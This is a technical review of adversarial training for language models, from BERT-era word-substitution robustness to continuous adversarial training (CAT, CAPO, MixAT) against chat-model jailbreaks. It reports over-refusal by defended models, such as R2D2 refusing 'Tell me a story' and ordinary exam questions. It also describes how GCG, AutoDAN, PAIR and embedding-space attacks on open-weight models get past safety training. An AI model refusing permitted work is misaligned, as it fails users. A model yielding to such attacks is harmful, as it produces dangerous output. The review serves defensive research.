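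*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, the best-known fixed set, which was built with the help of paid annotators. Each annotator saw a passage and a target label, and wrote statements that were definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, to match the label. They continued until the model misclassified a statement or they ran out of attempts. Other people then checked the label. In one example, the passage contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The annotator wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly classified it as correct.

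The annotators tried to fool BERT-large in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. Before each later round, the model was retrained on the earlier rounds' examples. All 3,200 test examples fooled the model of their round. The table gives accuracy in percent for large models trained on ANLI and three similar datasets. XLNet is another pre-trained encoder.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
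|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 49.3 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| RoBERTa with ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |

On the full test set, SMART scores 3.4 points higher than RoBERTa, and ALUM scores 3.3 points higher. Jiang and colleagues reported a gain of 7.4 points for SMART, and Liu and colleagues reported 7.3 for ALUM, because both compared their full test score with a RoBERTa score of 49.7. According to Nie and colleagues, 49.7 is RoBERTa's accuracy on a subset of the test set, written by annotators whose work never appears in the training data. RoBERTa's accuracy on the full test set is 53.7.

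Some of the remaining gain may come from how the examples were selected. XLNet is less accurate than RoBERTa on MNLI and on round 1 of ANLI, but more accurate on rounds 2 and 3, where annotators were looking for RoBERTa's mistakes. SMART and ALUM also score slightly lower than RoBERTa on round 1 and higher on the other two. The results for the smaller BERT model fit this pattern too. ALUM raised its accuracy over the longer-trained control by 3.6 points on round 1, which targeted a BERT model, but by only 2.2 and 1.3 points on rounds 2 and 3. Any change in training may help a model avoid its predecessor's particular mistakes, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes overall. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 test examples, so this pattern is only suggestive.

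Liu and colleagues also tested ALUM on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, and on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test. Adversarial SQuAD has two versions, AddSent and AddOneSent, both scored here by F1. The HellaSwag scores are accuracy on the development set.

| Test | BERT | BERT, longer training | BERT with ALUM | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large with ALUM |
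|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 72.3 | 75.5 |
| AddOneSent | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 | 85.0 | 86.2 |

(For RoBERTa, the original table appears to list F1 and exact-match scores in reverse order, since an exact-match score cannot exceed F1. The figures above assume that the higher number is F1.)

ALUM gained about four points over the longer-trained BERT on both versions of Adversarial SQuAD, compared with 1.2 points on ordinary SQuAD. But the adversarial versions leave more room for improvement. ALUM closed 10% of the gap to a perfect score on AddSent and 12% on both AddOneSent and ordinary SQuAD. It seems to have improved BERT's reading comprehension in general, with no extra benefit against distracting sentences. On HellaSwag's test set, ALUM raised RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 85.2% to 85.6%.

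None of these tests is adaptive, because their examples predate the models and nobody searched for the new models' own weaknesses. ANLI's construction, by contrast, was adaptive. After training on the first two rounds, RoBERTa scored 71.2% and 44.3% on their test sets. Annotators then attacked the retrained models and still found confirmed errors in 8.6% of the examples they collected. Jiang et al. and Liu et al. used the finished dataset and did not ask annotators to attack SMART or ALUM.

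### Attacks that query the model

A word-substitution attack tries to change the label a model gives a text by replacing words while preserving the text's meaning. TextFooler, one of the most common, removes each word in turn to measure how much it affects the model's prediction. It then replaces the most important words with similar ones that lower the probability of the correct label, until the prediction changes or no permitted replacements remain.

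Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared ten existing defences and one of their own under three attacks of this kind. They used IMDB and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They set the same four limits for every attack:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate replacements.
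- The attack may change 30% of the words in a news article, or 10% in a film review. At the average lengths of 44 and 208 words, this is about 13 and 21 words.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average article and 10,400 for an average review.

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts for each model. The table shows the percentage that each model still classified correctly. "Augmentation" means adding attacked texts to the training data, and FreeLB++ is their modified version of FreeLB.

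| Dataset | Training | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary BERT | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| AG News | Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| AG News | Standard ascent | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| AG News | FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| IMDB | Ordinary BERT | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
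| IMDB | Augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| IMDB | Standard ascent | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Ordinary FreeLB raised accuracy under every attack, by 9 to 19 points, although it uses no synonyms and was tuned for clean accuracy. Its benefits therefore extend beyond the radius used in training. But the attacks still fooled the model on more than half of the texts in every case.

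FreeLB++ removes the limit on the perturbation's length and takes many more ascent steps, apparently 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. It gained another 16 to 23 points over FreeLB in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, it scored 2.1 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance with 1,000 texts. FreeLB++ did far better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack on IMDB, so the lower score on AG News isn't explained by the fact that this attack takes its replacements from BERT's predictions instead of a list of similar words.

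Thirty steps take about ten times as much computation as FreeLB's usual three.

Li and colleagues also varied the radius on AG News while keeping the step size fixed. With standard ascent, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% at a radius of 0.01, 43.6% at 0.1 and 45.2% at 1. With FreeLB, it was 30.5%, 36.1% and 45.8%. FreeLB gained less from the increase to 0.1, probably because it averages over every point along the path to the final perturbation, including the nearly clean starting point.

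They concluded that a larger radius improves both clean accuracy and resistance to attack. Their results for standard ascent support this, but between the smallest and largest radius, FreeLB's clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.9% and its accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 43.6% to 42.5%.

The scores at a radius of 1 were identical to those with no limit, so the perturbations in this experiment probably never reached a length of 1. Even spread over a whole article, then, a perturbation was probably shorter than one typical BERT word embedding. Standard ascent and FreeLB more than doubled accuracy under TextFooler, although their perturbations were far shorter than the distance covered by a full set of substitutions. This supports the idea that training can push the decision boundary beyond the radius it uses.

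The best number of steps depends on whether the goal is clean accuracy or resistance to attack. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both standard ascent and FreeLB. Resistance to attack peaked at ten steps for standard ascent and 30 for FreeLB, then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that it declined because the perturbed examples had become too unlike the originals.

A defence can also score well by obstructing the attack's search for replacement words. SAFER, one of the other defences, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. When it averaged the copies' scores, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8%. When each copy cast a single vote, accuracy rose to 78.6% with the same underlying classifier. TextFooler finds promising replacements by looking for small drops in the correct label's probability. The votes are usually nearly unanimous, so a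 replacement that weakens the prediction often leaves the reported probability unchanged, and the attack stops. An attack designed for voting might do much better, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores when comparing defences.

### Training on real substitutions

An alternative is to train on the kind of text the attacker will produce. Researchers had usually done this offline, by attacking a trained model once, adding the altered texts to the data and training again. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) instead attacked the model throughout training, so that the examples reflected its weaknesses as they changed.

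They also designed a new attack based on best-first search. A greedy search makes the most damaging replacement at each step and never undoes it. Best-first search keeps a list of every altered text it has tried and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. If a series of replacements stops lowering that probability, the search returns to an earlier text. To save queries, the attack hides a word to estimate how much its position matters before trying synonyms there.

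Ivgi and Berant were concerned that existing attacks often changed the right answer. In one case, TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review, so a model that changed its prediction would be correct. They therefore allowed a synonym only if it had the same part of speech, kept a similar meaning as measured by a sentence encoder, and did not make the text much less probable under the language model GPT-2. At most 10% of the words could change. On IMDB, replaceable words had 3.6 synonyms on average, which still gives an average review about 10⁶⁴ possible versions.

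Twenty-five graduate students labeled original and attacked texts as a check on these rules. Their accuracy fell from 98% to 96% on IMDB, from 97% to 94.4% on film-review sentiment, and from 89% to 83.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Most attacked texts therefore kept their labels, although the drop on BoolQ suggests that some did not.

The table shows the percentage of texts, averaged over three runs, that neither TextFooler nor the best-first attack could get the model to misclassify with up to 2,000 queries each. The last column compares training time on IMDB with that of ordinary training.

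| Training | Film-review sentiment | IMDB | BoolQ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8 |
| Eight random variants of each text | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 8.0 |
| Best-first attack, offline | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60 |
| Best-first attack throughout training | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 271 |

Attacking the model throughout training was the most effective defence on all three datasets, but on IMDB it took 150 times as long as FreeLB. FreeLB offered the best balance of robustness and training time there, and beat the offline attack by 8 points in a small fraction of the time. On BoolQ, FreeLB did worse than adding eight random variants of each text, which needs no search but took more than twice as long to train. On film-review sentiment all the gains were small, partly because the average sentence had only about 28 permitted versions.

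This comparison favours the methods that train on substitutions, because they used the same synonyms and filters as the attacker, while FreeLB used neither. However, these methods did not need to train with the attacker's search method. The model trained with the best-first attack had 81.9% accuracy on IMDB under attack by a genetic algorithm that was not used in its training, compared with 54.1% for ordinary training.

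### Perturbing within the hull of a word's synonyms

A third approach still uses gradients for convenience but restricts perturbations to the region around real synonyms. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argued that a ball around a word fits its synonyms badly. A small ball leaves some out, and one large enough to include them all covers many irrelevant points. The smallest box that contains the synonyms, which others had used, also includes unnecessary volume, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

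They used the convex hull instead, which is the smallest convex region that contains the word and all its synonyms. Each point in it is a weighted average of their embeddings:

$$\hat v_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

Here s_ij is the *j*-th permitted substitute for word *i*, including the word itself, v gives its embedding, and w_ij is its weight.

In the toy example, the hull of "good" and "decent" is the straight line from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.1, −0.2). It does not contain "bad" at (0.2, −0.2), but the smallest box around the two words and a ball of radius 0.5 around "good" both do. If "decent" has weight *w*, the logit is 2.0 − 2.5*w*, so the worst point is "decent" itself, with a logit of −0.5. Training on that point would teach the classifier to treat "decent" as positive without training it on "bad".

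In a deep network the worst point may be a mixture that corresponds to no word. Dong and colleagues therefore add a term to the search that penalises the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. With two words, the entropy is 0.69 for equal weights, 0.20 for weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and zero when one word has all the weight. The attack, called ASCC, maximises

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid v(x))\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat v(x))\big]-\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathcal H(w_i)$$

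where L is the number of words, 𝓗 is the entropy, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. The algorithm computes the weights with a softmax function, which makes them positive and ensures that they add up to 1, so the search does not need a projection step. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the KL term. In one ablation, raising α from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under an attack called PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 80.6% to 82.2%.

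The method also updates the embeddings of all the synonyms in proportion to their weights, because the perturbed point is a weighted average of them. Adding an arbitrary vector to "good" would update the embedding of "good" but not that of "decent". Dong and colleagues put the resulting embeddings from their method into an otherwise normal LSTM and measured 73.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.9% for the undefended model.

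In the main IMDB test of ASCC, an LSTM's accuracy under a genetic attack was 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with perturbations in a ball and 79.0% with ASCC. The figures for a convolutional network were 7.0%, 36.7% and 78.2%. These differences are much larger than those between most defences for BERT, but the networks were small and the training used the attacker's own list of synonyms.

Li and colleagues tested ASCC on BERT with and without the attacker's synonym list. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 39.0% with that list and 28.2% with a different one, compared with 19.1% for ordinary BERT. Clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.4% with the attacker's list and 92.3% with the other. On IMDB, without the attacker's list, ASCC lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy and did worse than ordinary FreeLB under all three attacks. A hull protects only against the words used to build it, and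 a real attacker may use others.

Later work still searches the convex hull of a word's substitutes, but with a different method. *Less is More* (2023) gives more weight to less frequent substitutes instead of following the gradient of the loss.

### Why the studies disagree

Altinisik and colleagues, by contrast, found embedding perturbations to be the least robust of the approaches they compared. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and on the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, then measured how often four attacks succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent, so lower is better. "Prediction penalty", like SMART, penalises changes in the model's prediction. BERT-Attack here is a source of training examples.

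| Training | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, average of four attacks | Rotten Tomatoes, average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 80.6 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Standard ascent on embeddings | 94.7 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Prediction penalty on embeddings | 91.5 | 71.4 | 61.5 |
| Substitutions from BERT-Attack | 72.8 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Translation into another language and back | 45.9 | 41.6 | 56.5 |

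Altinisik and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded more often on IMDB after adversarial training on embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues found that the same kind of training reduced its success rate from 88.8% to 72.3%. The radius probably explains much of the disagreement. Altinisik and colleagues used three steps and a radius of 0.003. Li and colleagues found that standard ascent on AG News raised accuracy under TextFooler by only 2.7 points with a radius of 0.01, but by 24.5 points with a radius of 0.1. A radius as small as 0.003 could easily have no benefit, but this does not explain why the attack became more successful.

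The type of attack also matters. Standard ascent reduced A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB and from 33.8% to 20.9% on Rotten Tomatoes. A2T uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose which word to replace, whereas TextFooler removes words and observes the effect. Training on embedding perturbations flattens the loss around each text, so it may make the gradient less useful for choosing words without making the model much safer from attacks that do not use it.

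The scores depend even more on which substitutions are permitted. Ordinary BERT kept 10.3% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler in Li and colleagues' test, but 41.2% in Ivgi and Berant's, even though Ivgi and Berant combined two attacks. Both tests allowed changes to 10% of the words, but Li and colleagues allowed up to 50 candidates per word and about five times as many queries for an average review, while Ivgi and Berant filtered the candidates strictly. When Ivgi and Berant removed their limits and used TextFooler's own rules, their attacks succeeded almost every time.

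The absolute scores are therefore not comparable, but FreeLB raised them by similar amounts, 19 points in one study and 21 in the other. That agreement is better evidence for FreeLB than either score alone.

The limits on substitutions may also explain why studies disagree about how adversarial training affects clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues found that training on substituted words lowered it by 0.8 to 0.9 points on IMDB and by 0.7 to 1.7 on Rotten Tomatoes. They suggested that some substitutions had changed a text's meaning but not the label used in training. Ivgi and Berant filtered substitutions more strictly and found that using the best-first attack throughout training raised clean accuracy from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ, and lowered it by only 0.2 points on film-review sentiment.

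These three studies did not test SMART or ALUM. The closest substitute is the prediction penalty in the table above, which made BERT easier to attack on IMDB and barely changed the average on Rotten Tomatoes. That test used such a small radius that it is weak evidence of how the penalty would perform with larger perturbations. But Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also stated a very small radius, so their gains on ANLI are not a good reason to expect protection from an attacker who can query the model.

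## Adapting the training loop to chat models and jailbreaks

A chat model writes a response one word piece at a time instead of choosing a label. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues adapted embedding perturbations to defend these models against jailbreaks. They named their main algorithm CAT, and "continuous adversarial training" has since become the name for the whole approach.

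### Replacing an expensive search for text

They wanted an alternative that needed less computation than R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues introduced earlier in 2024 with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chat models. R2D2 trains the model on real text. It adds a string of word pieces to a harmful request, then alters the string to make a harmful answer more likely. The model has to score hundreds of candidate strings at every step.

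Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for one R2D2 example, and 10 forward and 10 backward passes for one CAT example. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses about 165.6 million passes and CAT about 234,000, a ratio of about 700. The paper's headline figure of 299 is the ratio for CAPO, its second algorithm. On one GPU, an update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, but R2D2's batches were four times as large.

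### Aiming the perturbation at a chosen answer

In FreeLB, the perturbation raises the loss on the correct label. With two labels, that is the same as making the wrong label more likely. But a chat model has countless possible responses, and a perturbation that only made a refusal less likely might produce nonsense instead of anything harmful. CAT therefore chooses a specific harmful response, ŷ, and searches for the perturbation that makes it most likely:

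$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i}\;\log p(\hat y\mid X+\delta)$$

Here X is the sequence of embeddings for the harmful request, and δᵢ is the perturbation of word piece *i*. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces, each given the request and the pieces before it. The search takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p(\hat y\mid X+\delta^{t})\big)$$

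and keeps each δᵢ within the radius. The sign function moves every number in the embeddings by the same amount, α, whereas FreeLB's normalised gradient moves the most influential words furthest.

Xhonneux and colleagues left two other designs for future work. One would search for the perturbation that makes the refusal least likely, and the other would compute a separate perturbation for each part of the loss. They also contrast CAT with concurrent work by Casper and colleagues, who perturbed a model's hidden layers without aiming at a particular output. The lack of a target output makes that method closer to the BERT-era loop.

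The training target also affects how large the perturbation radius can be. Zhu and colleagues kept perturbations small so that the correct label would stay the same. A harmful response is undesirable whatever the perturbed request means, so training the model not to produce it is still correct after a large perturbation. However, training the model to refuse could be a mistake if the perturbed embeddings resemble a harmless request, so a large radius may teach it to refuse too often.

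### Three terms in the loss

Once the search is over, CAT updates the model on a loss with three terms, which come from R2D2:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\tfrac12\log p(y\mid X+\delta^*)+\tfrac12\log p(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p(v\mid u)\Big]$$

The first term makes the refusal *y* more likely, and the second makes the harmful response less likely. The third is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, where *u* is a user's message and *v* is a good reply. Without it, a model could minimise the first two terms by refusing everything.

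Suppose that before the perturbation, a model refuses a request with probability 0.90 and gives the harmful response with probability 0.01. (Real responses have much smaller probabilities because they contain many word pieces.) The perturbation changes these to 0.50 and 0.40. Before weighting, the first term is −log 0.50, or 0.69, and the second is log 0.40, or −0.92. If an update changes the probabilities under the same perturbation to 0.80 and 0.10, the terms fall to 0.22 and −2.30.

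The first term cannot go below zero, but the second has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing its loss by making an already unlikely response even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training, and that models with extreme values stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set cut-offs of 0.5 for the first term and usually −5 for the second. In the toy example, these correspond to probabilities of 0.61 for the refusal and 0.007 for the harmful response. Beyond the cut-off, a term keeps only a thousandth of its gradient. (The formula in the paper has the inequality the other way round, which would suppress each term until it reached the cut-off. The appendix describes the version given here.)

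They also tried −log(1 − p(ŷ)) as the second term, which Mazeika and colleagues had recommended and which cannot go below zero. It gave a much worse balance between robustness and usefulness, and they could not find a model that had both. This may be because a long response has a tiny probability even when the model is likely to produce something similar, and this term has almost no gradient when the probability is that small.

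### The two loops side by side

CAT keeps the basic structure of adversarial training on embeddings. It perturbs the input by gradient ascent under a norm bound, trains the model on the perturbed input, and adds a loss to preserve ordinary behaviour. Miyato et al. and Jiang et al. also included an ordinary loss, but computed it on clean copies of the texts they perturbed, whereas CAT uses a separate set of harmless conversations.

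| Part of the loop | FreeLB | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Higher accuracy on ordinary test data | Resistance to jailbreaks without losing usefulness |
| Perturbed examples | Every training example | Harmful requests only |
| Aim of the search | Raise the loss on the correct label | Raise the probability of a chosen harmful response |
| Bound on the perturbation | One limit for the whole text | One limit for each word piece |
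| Direction of each step | Normalised gradient | Sign of the gradient |
| Ascent steps | 2 or 3 on GLUE | 10 |
| Points used in the update | All the points from which the search takes a step, averaged | The final point |
| Training target | The correct label | A refusal, and not the harmful response |
| Protection for ordinary behaviour | A nearly clean first pass | An ordinary loss on harmless conversations |
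| Meaning after the perturbation | Assumed unchanged | May change |

The table also shows that CAT dropped FreeLB's main innovation, which was to keep the parameter gradients from every ascent step. CAT discards them and runs new passes at the final point, like standard projected gradient ascent. Keeping them would save less computation here than it did in FreeLB, because the search computes only the probability of the harmful response, so its gradients could help with the second term of the loss but not the first.

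### Data, radius and trained weights

The harmful requests and responses come from HarmBench's training data. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The harmless conversations come from UltraChat200k, a general dialogue dataset, and outnumber the harmful requests seven to one.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average norm of a model's embeddings. They used 0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2, and 0.075 for Zephyr, a chat model of the same size. For Gemma and Phi-3, which have 2 and 3.8 billion parameters, the main text gives 0.1 but the table of settings gives 0.3. A relative radius of 0.05 allows a perturbation of roughly 5% of the text's norm, compared with about 2% for Miyato and colleagues on film reviews and the 0.02% implied by Jiang and colleagues' stated radius.

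Fully fine-tuning these models would take too much memory, so Xhonneux and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They attached the added weights to all the linear layers, which normally do not include the embedding table. If the embedding table stayed frozen, the model could not make the perturbation relatively smaller by enlarging its embeddings, as the BERT-era models could in a long training run.

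### CAPO, a version without harmless conversations

The second algorithm, CAPO, removes the third term of the loss and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid X)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid X)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here p₀ is the frozen copy, which receives the clean request. The formula adapts IPO, a method for training a model to prefer one response over another.

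In the toy example, the frozen model's odds of refusing are 0.90 to 0.01, or 90 to 1. With β = 0.25, the last term is 2, so the target odds under attack are e² times as high, or about 665 to 1. The actual odds start at 1.25 to 1, which gives a loss of about 39. The loss also rises if the odds go past the target, so CAPO has a built-in stopping point, whereas CAT needs cut-offs. A smaller β sets a higher target.

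In an earlier version based on a related preference method, Xhonneux and colleagues also gave the perturbed request to the frozen copy, and training became unstable. They argue that CAPO keeps the trained model from refusing everything by holding it close to the original. However, CAPO compares the two models only on harmful requests, so any protection for harmless conversations is indirect.

### Results on safety and usefulness

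Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests with three main attacks. GCG adds an optimised string to the request, AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt through many small variations, and PAIR has another chat model rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives each attack's success rate in percent, so lower is better. "Harmless answered" is the percentage of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model did not refuse, and MT-Bench scores its conversation quality out of 10.

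| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
| Gemma | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| Gemma | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3 | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3 | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3 | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Mistral | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
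| Mistral | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 5.51 |
| Zephyr | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 6.04 |

(The original table labels the Zephyr row "CAPO", but the text treats it as CAT. The text also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40%, not 60%.)

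CAT greatly reduced the success of GCG on every model, although it never trained on text attacks. It was less consistent against PAIR, which still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral and was as successful on Phi-3 as it was without CAT. This may be because CAT's perturbations stay too close to the original request to represent PAIR's more thorough rewrites.

CAPO's results on Phi-3 are the best in the table, and Xhonneux and colleagues describe that model as fully robust to every attack they ran. But in their appendix, another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, succeeded on 17.5% of requests. Zero successes in 40 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The comparison between the two algorithms is slightly uneven too, because CAPO trained on about 23,000 perturbed requests and CAT on about 6,200, counting repeats.

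R2D2 resisted GCG and AutoDAN completely but refused more than half of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because most harmful requests in its training data were blunt commands. The same polite phrasing also got it to answer some harmful requests. Common benchmarks miss this problem because they usually leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions, CAT's Zephyr model refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

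When Gemma was trained with CAPO on the same data but without perturbations, GCG's success fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request, compared with 52.5 points for the full method. Most of the reduction therefore depended on the perturbations. However, Xhonneux and colleagues did not report a control with random noise, so the experiment does not establish how much of the effect depends on the perturbations' adversarial direction.

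The second experiment replaced the ten ascent steps with a single step as long as the radius. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, slightly more than with ten steps, but scores on exam questions also fell a little further. A single step may be enough, as it was for Miyato and colleagues, but the experiment tested only one model and one attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between Gemma models' resistance to perturbed embeddings and their resistance to GCG. That p-value implies a sample of only four models, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that one kind of resistance predicts the other.

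### Open weights and access to the embedding layer

Miyato and colleagues assumed that attackers cannot access the embedding layer. That assumption is still reasonable when a company runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text.

The assumption no longer holds for models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone who downloads one can skip the embedding lookup and feed vectors directly into the first layer. Embedding perturbations, previously used only in training, can therefore be used in real attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues cite two papers by Schwinn and colleagues, from 2023 and 2024, as evidence that such attacks can undo a model's safety training. They add that these attacks are faster and succeed more often than attacks on text.

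CAT does not stop that attack, because someone with a private copy of the model can exceed the radius. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the perturbation succeeded against every model they tested, including those trained with CAT and CAPO. They ran this test to confirm that their models did not merely obstruct the gradient search, and the result supports that. But it also means that CAT is mainly useful for protecting models from people who can only send text.

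### What came from the BERT-era work

BERT-era papers influenced the decision by Xhonneux and colleagues to try adversarial training on embeddings. In their introduction, they cite FreeLB and SMART as evidence that the approach can work for language models. (They call BERT an encoder-decoder model, but it has only an encoder.) In their review of earlier work, they write that SMART made the embedding space smoother and improved generalisation, and that FreeLB made models less sensitive to changes in the embeddings. They also cite ALUM, DeBERTa and the token-aware method of Li and Qiu.

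The paper takes its formulas from other sources. The nested minimisation and maximisation comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the signed gradient step comes from Goodfellow and colleagues; both groups worked on images. The per-word bound comes from Schwinn and colleagues, the three-part loss from Mazeika and colleagues, and CAPO's loss from research on training models with preferences. The paper does not cite Miyato and colleagues, although Zhu and colleagues had described their own formulation as analogous to Miyato's.

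None of the five people who wrote the CAT paper worked on FreeLB, SMART, ALUM or the 2016 paper. However, Tom Goldstein, who helped develop FreeLB, also co-wrote *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Xhonneux and colleagues cite for an early, unsuccessful attempt at adversarial training for chat models.

Some methods for chat models resemble BERT-era ones without a documented connection. CAPO and SMART's proximal term both limit how far training can move the model's predictions. SMART's term compares the model with an average of its past versions, while CAPO compares it with a frozen copy, an idea taken from preference training.

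Later researchers also trace the method mainly to work outside language processing. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) describes continuous adversarial training (CAT) as inspired by defences for vision and audio models. The most plausible history is that CAT and the BERT-era methods both came from research on images, and that the BERT-era results encouraged researchers to try the idea again on language.

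### Perturbing a rewritten request

Dékány and colleagues addressed CAT's weakness against rewritten requests. In their method, MixAT, another language model first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The algorithm then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. The set of possible training inputs is

$$\big\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\big\}$$

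where R(x) contains the rewritten versions of the request *x*. Rewriting covers a distance that a small perturbation could not, and the gradient search then looks for the worst point nearby. By default, half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, because models trained mostly on rewritten requests could become less resistant to plain ones.

The researchers compared MixAT with CAT, with training on rewritten requests alone, and with DualAT, which alternates between unperturbed rewritten requests and perturbed originals. They ran seven tests on 40 HarmBench requests, one of which was to ask directly, and counted a request as a failure if any of the seven got a harmful answer. The table gives the percentage of failures, followed in brackets by the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. These requests sound as if they might be unsafe.

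| Model | No defence | CAT | Rewriting only | DualAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 100 (98.8) | 67.5 (50.0) | 77.5 (94.0) | 22.5 (47.2) | 15.0 (74.0) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90 (98.0) | 82.5 (48.4) | 70.0 (84.4) | 37.5 (32.8) | 25.0 (40.0) |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 100 (99.2) | 92.5 (52.4) | 85.0 (71.6) | not reported | 15.0 (40.4) |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 100 (98.8) | 82.5 (42.0) | 100 (92.0) | not reported | 7.5 (47.2) |

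(The text gives MixAT's failure rate on Zephyr as 12.5%.)

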